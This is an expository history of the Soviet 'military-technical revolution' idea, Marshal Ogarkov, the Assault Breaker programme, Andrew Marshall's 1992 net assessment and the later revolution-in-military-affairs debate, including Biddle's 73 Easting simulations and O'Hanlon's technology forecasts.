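# The Soviet "military-technical revolution", Andrew Marshall and the debate over a revolution in military affairs

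## Why Soviet officers expected a revolution in conventional war

"Military-technical revolution" (MTR) is a Soviet term for a period in which new technology, combined with new ways of fighting and organising, transforms war. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, some Soviet officers argued that such a period had begun. They expected sensors, computers and precision-guided munitions (bombs, missiles and shells that steer themselves to a target or are steered by an operator) to change conventional war as deeply as the tank and the aircraft had before 1945. The most prominent was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. In the United States, the idea was later tested in a 1992 assessment by Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American military power with that of rivals over the long term. The American debate that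 followed used another Soviet phrase, "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), and strategists now argue about artificial intelligence in the same terms.

### An attack in waves

The theory grew out of a military problem in central Europe. NATO (the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe) faced the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies) across the border between East and West Germany. The Pact had more tanks. Robert Tomes writes in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, that a NATO battalion at the front might have met as many as 120 of them within half an hour. If NATO's line gave way, it expected to use short-range "tactical" nuclear weapons.

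That threat shaped the Soviet plan of attack. Troops had to mass to break through, but massed troops were an ideal nuclear target. In *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Dima Adamsky, a scholar of military innovation, describes how Soviet planners dealt with this problem in the 1960s. They would hold their divisions back in successive waves, or "echelons", and mass them only at the front, too close to NATO's own soldiers for NATO to use a nuclear weapon. The first echelon would open gaps where Soviet nuclear strikes had wrecked the defence, and the later ones would drive through into the rear.

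The weak point was the time that the later echelons spent on the road. NATO planners came to group these "follow-on forces" by whether they were 24, 48 or 72 hours from the front, with the last group about 150 kilometres behind the Soviet forward line. If NATO could stop them on the way, the first echelon would fight alone. As late as February 1981, *Decisions To Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, noted that only manned aircraft flying into enemy airspace could attack moving armour at that depth without nuclear weapons. Egypt's Soviet-made air defences had shown in the war of October 1973 how dangerous such flights could be.

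### One strike, from radar to tank

Soviet officers thought a "reconnaissance-strike complex" might replace those aircraft. This was a network linking wide-area sensors, automated command and long-range precision weapons to find and hit targets quickly. The clearest example was Assault Breaker, an American programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 1978. It combined an airborne radar, a ground station, a missile and small guided weapons.

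The plan was for an aircraft to stay well back from the front and scan the far side with a radar called Pave Mover, which alternated between mapping the ground in detail and picking out whatever moved. When the radar detected a column of tanks, the data would go to a ground station, where computers would process them and combine them with reports from other sensors, and officers would decide whether to fire. A launcher would then fire a ballistic missile with a range of 100 to 120 kilometres. The missile would steer at first by its own gyroscopes. The aircraft's radar would then track it along with the tanks and send it corrections.

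Near the column, the missile enters a volume of air that the engineers called the "basket" and releases up to 20 submunitions, small weapons that search for targets on their own. Two submunition designs competed. The first glides over the ground, scans a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide for engine heat, and dives into the tank it finds. The second, the Skeet, spins through the air until its sensor passes over a vehicle, then fires a copper slug down through the vehicle's thin top armour.

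The missile's own guidance was accurate enough to hit a bridge, but hitting a moving column also required recent information. If a column was driving at 20 kilometres an hour, a report ten minutes old was wrong by more than three kilometres, several times the width of the strip that a gliding submunition could search. The Soviets were therefore interested in shortening what Adamsky calls the "detection to destruction" cycle.

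Massed forces became the target because of cost. The US Army had dropped an earlier rocket project because it needed too many missiles to kill tanks one at a time. A missile with 20 submunitions makes sense where many vehicles travel close together, as they do in an echelon on the march. Soviet planners had already spread their troops out for fear of nuclear weapons, and now conventional warheads might also make it dangerous to mass them.

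The system was unreliable in tests. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists 14 flights in 1981 and 1982, few of them free of problems. The final trials, in New Mexico in late 1982, included several failures. In the last trial, five heat-seeking submunitions each hit a different tank, but the tanks were stationary and a radar on the ground stood in for the one in the aircraft. Skeet submunitions scored no hits in any of the final trials. Nobody ever tested the system against a group of moving tanks, the target it was built to attack. GAO had already warned that the Pentagon still needed to prove the concept feasible and affordable, and to find a way for the Army and the Air Force to run it together. The two services never adopted it as a single system, though DARPA's *Assault Breaker* traces a later surveillance aircraft and an Army missile back to it.

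### What Ogarkov argued

Soviet writers already had a term for this sort of change, having written since the 1950s of a nuclear "revolution in military affairs". In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (1986), the American analyst Mary FitzGerald traces Ogarkov's account of that revolution through his writings. On his account, armies fitted nuclear bombs into existing methods as extra firepower while the bombs were few and carried by aircraft. Once the numbers grew and missiles could cross continents, commanders had to rethink the role of every service and the conduct of war as a whole. On this view, the revolution came some years after the weapon. Soviet forecasters counted mechanised warfare as the century's first such revolution and nuclear missiles as the second, and by the mid-1970s they were announcing a third.

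Ogarkov's case for a revolution in conventional war starts from the premise that the nuclear arsenal was useless. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said in a 1977 speech at Tula that the Soviet Union did not seek the superiority needed for a first strike, and Soviet military thinkers had concluded that neither side could protect itself from the other's retaliation. In 1983 Ogarkov wrote in *Red Star*, the armed forces' newspaper, that a defender would always keep enough warheads to retaliate, and so "only suicides can gamble on a nuclear first strike". In a May 1984 interview with the same newspaper, he called limited nuclear war a fantasy, because any limited use would lead both sides to use their arsenals. His 1985 book, *History Teaches Vigilance*, described a break with earlier views even on whether one could wage war with nuclear weapons at all.

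Ogarkov also argued in the 1984 interview that conventional weapons were gaining so much reach and destructive power that the change was "making them almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov and The New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) collects dozens of Soviet statements which show that Ogarkov and his colleagues were comparing the military tasks each kind of weapon could perform. Conventional missiles could now attack airfields, headquarters and nuclear launchers that had once required a nuclear warhead, and one general put the range of such missiles at up to 2,500 kilometres. A writer in *Red Star* added in 1986 that precision weapons left no radioactive ground for one's own troops to cross and needed no ranging shots, which made surprise easier.

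Ogarkov's wilder predictions included weapons "based on new physical principles", which other marshals explained as lasers and beams. In 1983 he also wrote that science was making it possible to destroy all life over enormous areas without nuclear weapons. No such weapons appeared before he died in 1994.

Soviet officers had not settled whether a war with the new weapons would stay conventional. Ogarkov wrote that such a war "could" escalate, whereas a limited nuclear war would inevitably do so, and FitzGerald relies heavily on that choice of words. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, wrote in February 1984 that a world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons began it. FitzGerald treats Kulikov's statement as an anomaly, but a fair number of officers may have privately agreed with it.

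If Ogarkov was right on both counts, the Soviet Union had the wrong kind of army. He wrote in 1981 that main weapon systems now changed every ten or twelve years, and that military thinking must not lag behind. Commanders had long planned operations for a single "front", a group of armies. Missiles and aircraft could now reach well beyond a front, so he wanted to plan one operation for a whole theatre of war, with several fronts acting together. He attacked a "stubborn, mechanical, unthinking attachment to the old ways" and wanted better command systems and officers willing to experiment.

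The General Staff tested some of these ideas in its Zapad-83 manoeuvres, which Adamsky reports rehearsed a war with precision weapons on both sides. Part of the plan was the "operational manoeuvre group", a force of armoured divisions that would push into NATO's rear early in the war, before NATO's missiles could hit it on the road.

### Computers, money and a dismissal

The Soviet Union lacked the industry for such a revolution. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) quotes Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former official, who in 1992 recalled an off-the-record conversation with Ogarkov nine years earlier. Ogarkov told him that modern military power rested on computers, and that small children in America played with them while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. He said his country would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution,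 and that the question was whether it could have one without a political revolution.

The story rests on Gelb's memory, and he told it after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the remark looked prophetic. Other evidence supports the remark, though. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to start a new stage in building the forces. In 1970 Soviet planners had called for a 260 per cent rise in computer production. Leese writes that the industry could never deliver this; it copied an IBM design, and the state bought or stole much of the rest. In Afghanistan the Soviet army could connect its reconnaissance, command and firepower only in a few local operations.

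In September 1984 the leadership removed Ogarkov as Chief of the General Staff. Many Western analysts concluded that he was removed for demanding new technology. FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute over this within the Soviet military. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, and Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov, were publishing much the same views on precision weapons.

A censored press was unlikely to report a quarrel between a minister and his chief of staff, but FitzGerald recorded one hint of it. At a conference in June 1983, Ustinov warned against haste in adopting untested views, while Ogarkov complained of "bureaucratism and seniority". Adamsky describes a deep rift between the two men. Ogarkov had opposed the intervention in Afghanistan, they disagreed about procurement, and Ustinov wanted the General Staff under his ministry's control. Ogarkov's reform proposals found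 no backers in the Kremlin. Most plausibly, the marshals agreed on the importance of the new weapons and fell out over money and authority. After his dismissal, Ogarkov moved to a command in Poland, which he held until 1988, and the military publishing house brought out his most outspoken book within seven months, which suggests that he was not dismissed for his views on the new weapons.

### Foresight or reaction?

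Adamsky gives a careful version of another popular account, in which the Soviets foresaw a revolution that the Americans were building without noticing. He argues that Western commanders saw deep strikes as a way to deal with the second echelon in Germany, while Soviet theorists saw a break in the history of war comparable to those of the 1920s and the 1950s. He explains the difference by culture. He describes Russian society as collectivist and reliant on context to convey meaning, and connects these traits with a style of thought that takes in the whole before the parts.

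The dates fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that Soviet officers took the idea from American work. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel recommended combining the parts of what became Assault Breaker. War on the Rocks quotes William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, as arguing around the time the programme began that precision weapons had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". Soviet military journals began to cover Western deep-strike technology heavily in 1978. The first Soviet mention of a "reconnaissance-fire complex", a term related to "reconnaissance-strike complex", came in 1979 and was rather obscure. Fuller discussions from 1983 credited the idea to the United States, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a "foreign term".

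All these Soviet details come from Adamsky. In his account, Soviet forecasters had started their own inquiry by the mid-1970s, before the new Western doctrines existed, and their study of American programmes then fed into it. That seems right. Culture may help explain the breadth of the result, but there are more direct causes. Soviet officers had inherited a theory of striking an enemy through his entire depth from Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky's circle in the 1930s, and they worked in an official military science whose purpose was forecasting. Assault Breaker also threatened their own echelons. Officers in that position will judge a weapon by what it could do if it worked, and American analysts later thought the Soviets had given the programme far more credit than it deserved. In 1984 it would have been hard to tell whether Soviet officers were showing foresight or overestimating the programme.

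Soviet writing about the West is hard to interpret even now, partly because, as FitzGerald warns, Soviet authors often used "U.S. doctrine" as a foil for their own present and planned doctrine. An article on NATO's plan to win in Europe with surprise conventional strikes might be intelligence, propaganda or a Soviet plan presented as NATO's. FitzGerald leans towards the last reading. When Ogarkov's 1985 book dropped his usual charge that the United States relied mainly on nuclear weapons, she took this as a sign of change in Soviet thinking. She may well be right, but her method is hard to test, since almost anything a Soviet author wrote about NATO can count as evidence about Moscow. The use of foils also weakens the case that Soviet officers were simply reacting to the United States, because an author disguising a Soviet idea would be expected to call it a "foreign term".

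Statements about the Soviet forces themselves are more reliable. Ogarkov wrote in 1983 that they were developing methods for fighting an enemy who had precision weapons and automated command, and the exercises of those years support this. American readers of the Soviet journals, including Marshall's office, had to decide whose plans the other statements described.

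## Andrew Marshall's office and the case that a revolution had begun

Andrew Marshall's office used the Soviet articles before it had decided whether they were right. Marshall was an economist who had spent two decades on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* (2015), he became director of the Office of Net Assessment in October 1973, after a short spell under Henry Kissinger at the National Security Council. The office could advise and pay for research, but it had no power over forces or weapons programmes. It had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

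Adamsky describes the office's method in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*. Marshall wanted to know how a rival's institutions actually behaved, whereas game theory and similar tools assumed that both sides weighed costs and benefits rationally. He wrote in 1982 that any American assessment of the strategic balance should include a best guess at how Soviet officers would assess it, using their own scenarios and measures of success. He read the Soviet writers himself and paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés, whom the CIA generally ignored as too biased.

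The CIA had translated much of the same military literature and understood the reconnaissance-strike complex well, but it still expected new technology to bring only "evolutionary improvements in individual systems". Marshall's office drew a different conclusion. In a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published edition of the 1992 assessment, Marshall recalled that in the mid-to-late 1970s his staff noticed that Soviet officers were theorising about weapons that Americans were building, and that the officers seemed very worried. His staff decided that the United States should invest more in those weapons to worry the Soviets further, which would have worked even if the Soviet theory was wrong.

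In the late 1980s, Marshall's office examined the Soviet claim that a revolution had begun. In 1988 Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf led a working group of a government commission on long-term strategy. The group looked twenty years ahead and found that Soviet and Western experts listed roughly the same important technologies. The Soviet writers had thought more systematically about how those technologies would change tactics and strategy, whereas Americans tended to ask whether a given weapon was feasible, what it would cost and when it would arrive.

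### The 1992 assessment

In January 1991, during the first days of the air war against Iraq, Marshall met Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who had recently joined his staff. They discussed how anyone would recognise a new "blitzkrieg" if they saw one. Marshall formally began the assessment on 1 August 1991. Krepinevich wrote it, and the office circulated it in July 1992.

Marshall usually relied on one analyst or a small group, but this time he convened many panels of officers and outside specialists because he wanted them to develop a shared vocabulary. The panels agreed that a revolution was under way. In a cover memo included in the Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall told the defence secretary that the degree of consensus was surprising and that the Gulf War had done much to create it. The consensus is weak evidence, because Marshall already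 suspected the answer when he set up the panels, and they met soon after a lopsided American victory. The Soviet theory they endorsed was also partly speculation about American programmes. Krepinevich's argument from history is the stronger part of the case.

Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution as a combination of four elements that fundamentally alters how armed forces operate: technological change, the building of new technology into military systems, new operational concepts (plans for how forces will use their weapons together to win a campaign), and changes in organisation. He thought that military capabilities might soon rise by "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over similar forces of the previous ten to twenty years, but he gave no calculation. He also wrote that a revolution changes how people measure military effectiveness, so it is unclear which measure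 would rise tenfold.

The word "revolution" referred to the size of the change rather than its speed. The shift from trench warfare to mechanised warfare took a generation, and nuclear weapons and their doctrine took ten to fifteen years to emerge.

Krepinevich based his forecast on better ways to collect and pass on information, longer-range and more accurate conventional weapons, and computer simulation. Together these would make war a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which anything an enemy could locate and track would probably be destroyed. An attacker might then hit the most important targets throughout a country at once, without first defeating the army in front of it. Tanks, manned aircraft and large surface warships would become less central, and smaller, stealthier weapons that depended on a network would matter more. Krepinevich did not advise scrapping the old forces,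 since the United States had no equal rival and technology was changing so fast that a new arsenal might soon need replacing.

He worried more about organisation. Commanders in the Gulf War had received more information than they could use. For years the usual remedy had been to enlarge their staffs, which had not worked. He described "state-of-the-art information systems harnessed to antiquated military organizations". Businesses had done better by removing layers of management, and he thought armed forces would have to let junior commanders see information that higher headquarters had rationed. He expected resistance, because headquarters drew much of their power from controlling information.

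### France in 1940

Marshall's office returned often to the German defeat of France, which shows how the four elements were supposed to work together.

The internal combustion engine, the aircraft and the radio were largely in place by 1918, but turning them into dependable military systems took longer. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks breached the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but tanks broke down and the radios were bulky and short-ranged. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), two naval officers in Marshall's office, noted that years passed before tanks were reliable enough to lead a fast advance.

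The operational concept was to concentrate tanks and aircraft, break through the main line of resistance, and keep moving before the defender could recover. Radio let the parts of the force work together. The new organisation was the panzer division, which combined tanks with other arms. Only part of the German army had to be organised this way, since ordinary infantry and artillery could follow through the gap.

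Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940. Krepinevich judged that British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, but the French had prepared to use theirs "to wage World War I more effectively". Britain had pioneered mechanised warfare, its strategists J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had described the new way of fighting, and it had set up an independent tank corps to test ideas. But it never reorganised its army to fight that way, partly because it hoped to avoid sending an army to the Continent. Germany could not avoid a continental war and feared another long one. The Treaty of Versailles had also taken away its tanks and aircraft, so it had little old equipment to build its plans around.

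This is a good comparison because the technology was similar on both sides and the results were so different. But it covers only one campaign, and FitzSimonds and van Tol accept that many factors contributed to the Allied collapse. They add that few observers would have guessed in 1939 how far apart the armies were, which suggests that a revolution is hard to spot in advance. A revolution also doesn't always give one side the lead. The United States and Japan both built fleets around aircraft carriers between the wars, and neither gained the dominance that Germany briefly had on land.

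Krepinevich thought the United States in 1992 was in a position like that of the early 1920s. He saw the Gulf War, like Cambrai, as a glimpse of what new systems might do. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems and had realised only a fraction of the systems' potential. Hardly anyone had written operational concepts for them.

Almost no evidence could count against this comparison, because old tactics and muddled organisation are what one would expect of a revolution still in its early 1920s. The predicted timetable also lengthened. In 1992 Krepinevich thought the change could take another one or two decades. In a memo of May 1994, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall wrote of 20 to 30 years and called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* reported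 that he told a Senate committee a year later that his office was investigating a change over the next twenty to fifty years. His candour is admirable, but a defence secretary can check little in a forecast that extends fifty years.

### What the office wanted from the Pentagon

The 1992 assessment ended with four "strategic management issues" for senior officials, and none of them called for a large purchase of weapons.

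The first was how to identify the right innovations. Most American thinking had been about large battles on land and in the air, and Krepinevich wanted similar work on war at sea, in space and over information. Marshall suggested war games, field exercises and experimental units.

The second issue was getting the services to adopt new methods. Krepinevich found that major peacetime innovations had usually needed senior officers who supported the idea and could protect the careers of younger officers working on it, so new promotion paths would matter as much as new ideas.

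The third issue was procurement. The Pentagon's system called for precise requirements at the start, which nobody could write while operational concepts were still changing. Krepinevich wanted the services to be able to buy moderate numbers of new weapons for experiments. The last issue was whether to develop the new capabilities with allies, lend them out to make other countries dependent on the United States, or keep a lead over every other country.

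Marshall did not treat this as urgent. In his cover memo, he gave priority to shrinking the forces after the Cold War without demoralising them, and put off the main push for experiments for two or three years. By 1994 he was willing to cut the forces further, and to lower the readiness of some units, to free money for long-term work. In a memo of August 1993, he had called "a more active search" for changes in doctrine, operational concepts and organisation the most important task of the next few years. *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (Lawrence, 2025) reproduces the memo, though Lawrence, a military historian, says he has always believed in an *evolution* in military affairs.

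### The rivals it expected

Krepinevich sorted possible competitors by their technology, money and skilled people. He placed Germany and Japan among those able to compete at once, and China, India and Israel among those that might begin in about ten years. France and Russia could fall into either group. Marshall judged in his memo that Russia was unlikely to compete effectively for a decade or more. Krepinevich's ranking measured the ability to compete, but Germany and Japan were American allies with little reason to do so.

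Krepinevich thought a poorer enemy was the greater concern for the next ten to twenty years. In a section called "One Possible Threat" he imagined a "Streetfighter State" that had missiles, some guided weapons and perhaps a few nuclear warheads, and was willing to accept heavy losses. It would begin with terrorism and subversion, at a level unlikely to provoke an American military response. If war came, it might attack satellites or explode nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere, where the electromagnetic pulse would harm American electronics far more than its own. It would hold hostages at likely targets and place its forces beside reactors and chemical plants. If American troops occupied the country, they would face an insurgency.

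Krepinevich said this was probably a worst case, because it assumed a capable leadership and a committed population. Still, it was a serious objection to his more hopeful passages, because finding a target and hitting it precisely solves little if the enemy has put hostages or a reactor next to it.

Marshall also expected stronger rivals to catch up. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work quoted him as predicting in 1993 that adversaries would one day have "guided munitions parity" with the United States, and that this would make a major difference. Work was speaking 22 years later, so the wording may be inexact, but the idea fits the 1992 assessment, in which Krepinevich had already called a long-term American monopoly impractical. Work named Russia and China as the states approaching parity. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese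 defence white papers, as saying of Marshall, "We translated every word he wrote."

In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay in The National Interest, Krepinevich gave the historical reasons for expecting rivals. The 1992 assessment had gone back only to the Napoleonic Wars and listed about four earlier revolutions. In the essay he counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century, starting with the one in which English archers and Swiss pikemen ended the dominance of heavy cavalry, and drew seven lessons from these revolutions.

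One lesson was that a country's military lead no longer lasted long. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 to make every other battleship obsolete, but by 1910 Germany had partly offset the advantage. Another was that a much poorer country could compete for a time, as Japan did when it built a first-rate naval air force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. Revolutions did not always raise costs. Archers, for example, were cheaper to equip and train than armoured horsemen. Krepinevich concluded that American dominance was less secure at the start of a revolution than it would be once the new methods were established.

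The longer list made the theory less precise because it included changes that happened slowly. Gunpowder was known in Europe by 1267, cannon appeared on battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later, and almost another century passed before they transformed sieges. Krepinevich replied that such changes resemble water freezing, in that they build gradually until people recognise that the old methods no longer work. This is a reasonable account of how change feels to those living through it, but it is less helpful for prediction because people can identify the turning point only after passing it.

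### The change of name and the fog of war

The office completed a second, more comprehensive assessment in July 1993. Around this time it replaced the term "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", because some readers thought the first term referred almost entirely to technology. FitzSimonds and van Tol gave the same reason in 1994. Krepinevich later preferred "military revolution".

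The new name did not prevent a focus on technology. Adamsky quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote that once the idea became widely known it was "captured by a profoundly technological view". Krepinevich had somewhat encouraged that view in his text, where he listed promising weapons and hoped to strike an enemy's "central nervous system" at the outset.

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, went much further than the 1992 assessment. He wanted to connect the services' sensors, communications and precision weapons into a "system of systems" that would let commanders see nearly everything of military importance across a large battlefield. His 2000 book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, takes its title from the traditional phrase for a commander's uncertainty. In the 1992 assessment, the aim was an "information gap", meaning that American forces would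 know more than the enemy. Krepinevich expected the enemy to respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming, and pointed out how much the United States had failed to learn about Iraq's missiles and nuclear sites.

Marshall's own staff criticised the stronger version of the argument. In *The Coming Military Revolution*, FitzSimonds (1995) noted that the Pentagon had made "near perfect real-time knowledge of the enemy" a formal goal. He doubted that anyone could know a foreign society well enough to pick the targets whose loss would make it give up. Estimates of the number of such targets in a single country differed by orders of magnitude, and nobody could test them without a war. It might also remain cheaper to hide targets than to find them.

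His most interesting objection was that people are the slowest part of a fast network. Commanders who wanted to act within minutes might have to hand decisions to machines and would then see less of the battle, though the technology was supposed to show them everything. He also feared that two countries with such forces would each believe that waiting meant defeat, and so have a reason to strike first.

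Marshall led the office until 2015. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had promised to rebuild it. Hegseth restored the office in a reduced form that October, according to a Washington Post report listed in the online reference entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

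## The case against a revolution, and what the wars since 1991 show

The political scientist Stephen Biddle and the strategist Colin Gray, two of the most prominent critics in the American RMA debate, agreed with Marshall's office that the new weapons were formidable. But Biddle doubted that they would decide battles between competent armies, and Gray doubted that winning battles would settle as much as the advocates hoped.

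Biddle argues that firepower has been lethal enough since the early twentieth century to destroy any large force that moves in the open, and that later technology has mainly increased the range at which this happens. By 1918 armies had learned to cope by dispersing, using cover and concealment, firing to keep the enemy's heads down while small units moved, and combining tanks, infantry and artillery so that each protected the others. Biddle calls this the "modern system". The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* presents it as his answer to the claim that today's battlefield differs in kind from earlier ones. Armies that have mastered the system offer advanced weapons few targets, so it is the other armies that suffer more each time the enemy's weapons improve.

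Gray (2006) was friendlier to the idea. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, he defined an RMA as a radical change in the character or conduct of war, and found the concept useful. But he distinguished warfare, the fighting itself, from war, a political relationship between the two sides. An army could transform how it fights and still fail if its victories did not produce the political result its government wanted. He also argued that every military revolution prompts a search for antidotes, which may be political as well as technical, and that the search eventually succeeds.

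Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, revisits a 1996 article in which Gray argued that any American lead would be brief. Enemies would study whatever had worked, and much of the technology was commercial and would spread quickly. A force that depended on information would also suffer badly if it lost that information. Krepinevich had said similar things about rivals, so Gray disagreed less with the 1992 assessment than with enthusiasts such as Admiral Owens.

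### Did technology win the Gulf War?

The Gulf War was the advocates' best evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in 1995 that coalition aircraft could hit 150 separate targets on the first day, while the US Eighth Air Force struck about fifty sets of targets in all of 1943. The coalition then beat an army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts this loss rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The closest published forecast of casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

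GAO found in a 1997 evaluation of the Gulf War air campaign that guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the munitions used and 84 per cent of their cost. The Pentagon had reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its target with 80 per cent of its bombs, but GAO put the figure at between 41 and 60 per cent. It also rejected the slogan "one target, one bomb", because aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target that analysts judged destroyed. These findings weaken the claims made for the weapons more than the theory of a revolution, because even a 41 per cent hit rate was far better than unguided bombs had achieved in earlier wars.

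Biddle objected that bombing could not explain the result because it had left too much of the Iraqi army intact. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them belonged to divisions that fought back. The German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Biddle also rejected the rival theory that the Iraqis would not fight. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller described them as confused and terrified. That was true of the conscripts on the border, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, held its positions and counterattacked.

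Better tanks do not explain the result either. US Marine units with 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than Army units with modern ones. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest equipment usually lost to a practised opposing force in simulated Soviet-made tanks, although that force knew the ground better.

Biddle's main case is a battle on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting. The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was advancing through a sandstorm when it met a Republican Guard brigade. One American unit of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley.

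The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and let them see through the sandstorm at distances where the Iraqis saw nothing. But the Iraqis had also made two serious errors. They had piled sand around their tanks on the surface instead of digging them in. The piles were the only distinctive features on a flat plain, and American shells went straight through them. The Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, and some apparently ran for air-raid shelters when the first shells landed.

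Analysts had recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and the US Army ran versions that corrected the Iraqi errors, removed American technology or broke up the American formation. The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
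|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air (as in the real battle) | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | None | Almost 50 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
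| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air, but a strung-out attack | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither error, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Properly dug-in tanks stayed below ground level until the Americans were close enough to see with ordinary sights, so thermal sights lost most of their advantage. American losses also rose, to 40, when the Iraqis were as careless as before but the Americans had neither technology. Biddle concluded that skill and technology had worked together, because the new weapons made mistakes far more damaging and the Iraqis made many.

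These runs support the advocates more than Biddle allowed. When the Iraqis corrected only one of the two errors, the fully equipped Americans still destroyed them and lost five vehicles or fewer. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, stressed that the error-free Iraqis in the simulation were as skilled as American troops in every respect. Few likely enemies of the United States could reach that standard. If advanced technology brings victory with few losses over everyone below it, that is a very large change in warfare. The simulation also tested tank sights and the side effects of air power in a single battle, so it provides little evidence about the long-range missiles and wide-area sensors at the centre of Ogarkov's theory.

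Biddle wrote the *Commentary* to answer several published replies. Daryl Press had argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough to win. His evidence included a fight at Burqan, where Marines with older weapons beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that beating off an attack is much easier than attacking prepared positions, which most coalition troops had to do. Press also thought the armour of the newest American tank made it nearly invulnerable however well the enemy fought. But at Wadi al Batin the Iraqis knocked out four of these tanks with hits from the side or rear, although at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits in total.

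Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the victory partly to the coalition's better picture of events and wrote that air power had "blinded" the Iraqis. Yet after the ground war began, the Iraqis moved about five divisions into the path of the main American advance. Mahnken and Watts insisted that Biddle could not rule out a revolution in the coming years. Biddle agreed, but thought that people who predict a radical change should have to produce the evidence. He was right, because a forecast that no battle could contradict is of little use to a planner.

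The two camps disagreed less about the 1991 Gulf War than their tone suggests. Krepinevich wrote in The National Interest that American operations in the Gulf did not meet the historical criteria for a revolution, but he and Biddle disagreed about what would come next.

### Did the technology advance as forecast?

Advocates of a revolution in the 1990s often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and argued that rockets, vehicles and other equipment were starting to improve at a similar pace. In a book published in 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, tried to test the forecast of a revolution by dividing military technology into 29 kinds and predicting how far each would advance by 2020. He relied on basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts, including some at weapons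 laboratories. Physics counted against some advocates' expectation that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent", for example, because no electromagnetic wavelength travels more than about 200 metres through water.

He used three grades. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of per cent in range, speed or some other quality, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not previously attempt. He rated 19 technologies moderate, eight high and only two, computer hardware and software, revolutionary.

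In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) reviewed his own earlier forecasts and judged that events had generally supported his caution. He added only robotics to the technologies he classed as revolutionary. Missile defence, hunting submarines and most infantry combat were still about as hard as they had been in 2000.

His grades for his forecasts are worse than his summary suggests. All eight of the "high" forecasts were wrong. Robotics advanced more than he expected, and the other seven technologies, including chemical sensors and laser communications, advanced less. He was right about computers and about 17 of the 19 technologies that he expected to improve slowly. His forecasts were therefore much better at identifying slow improvement than at predicting where the larger changes would come. He assigned the grades himself and admits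 that they are subjective.

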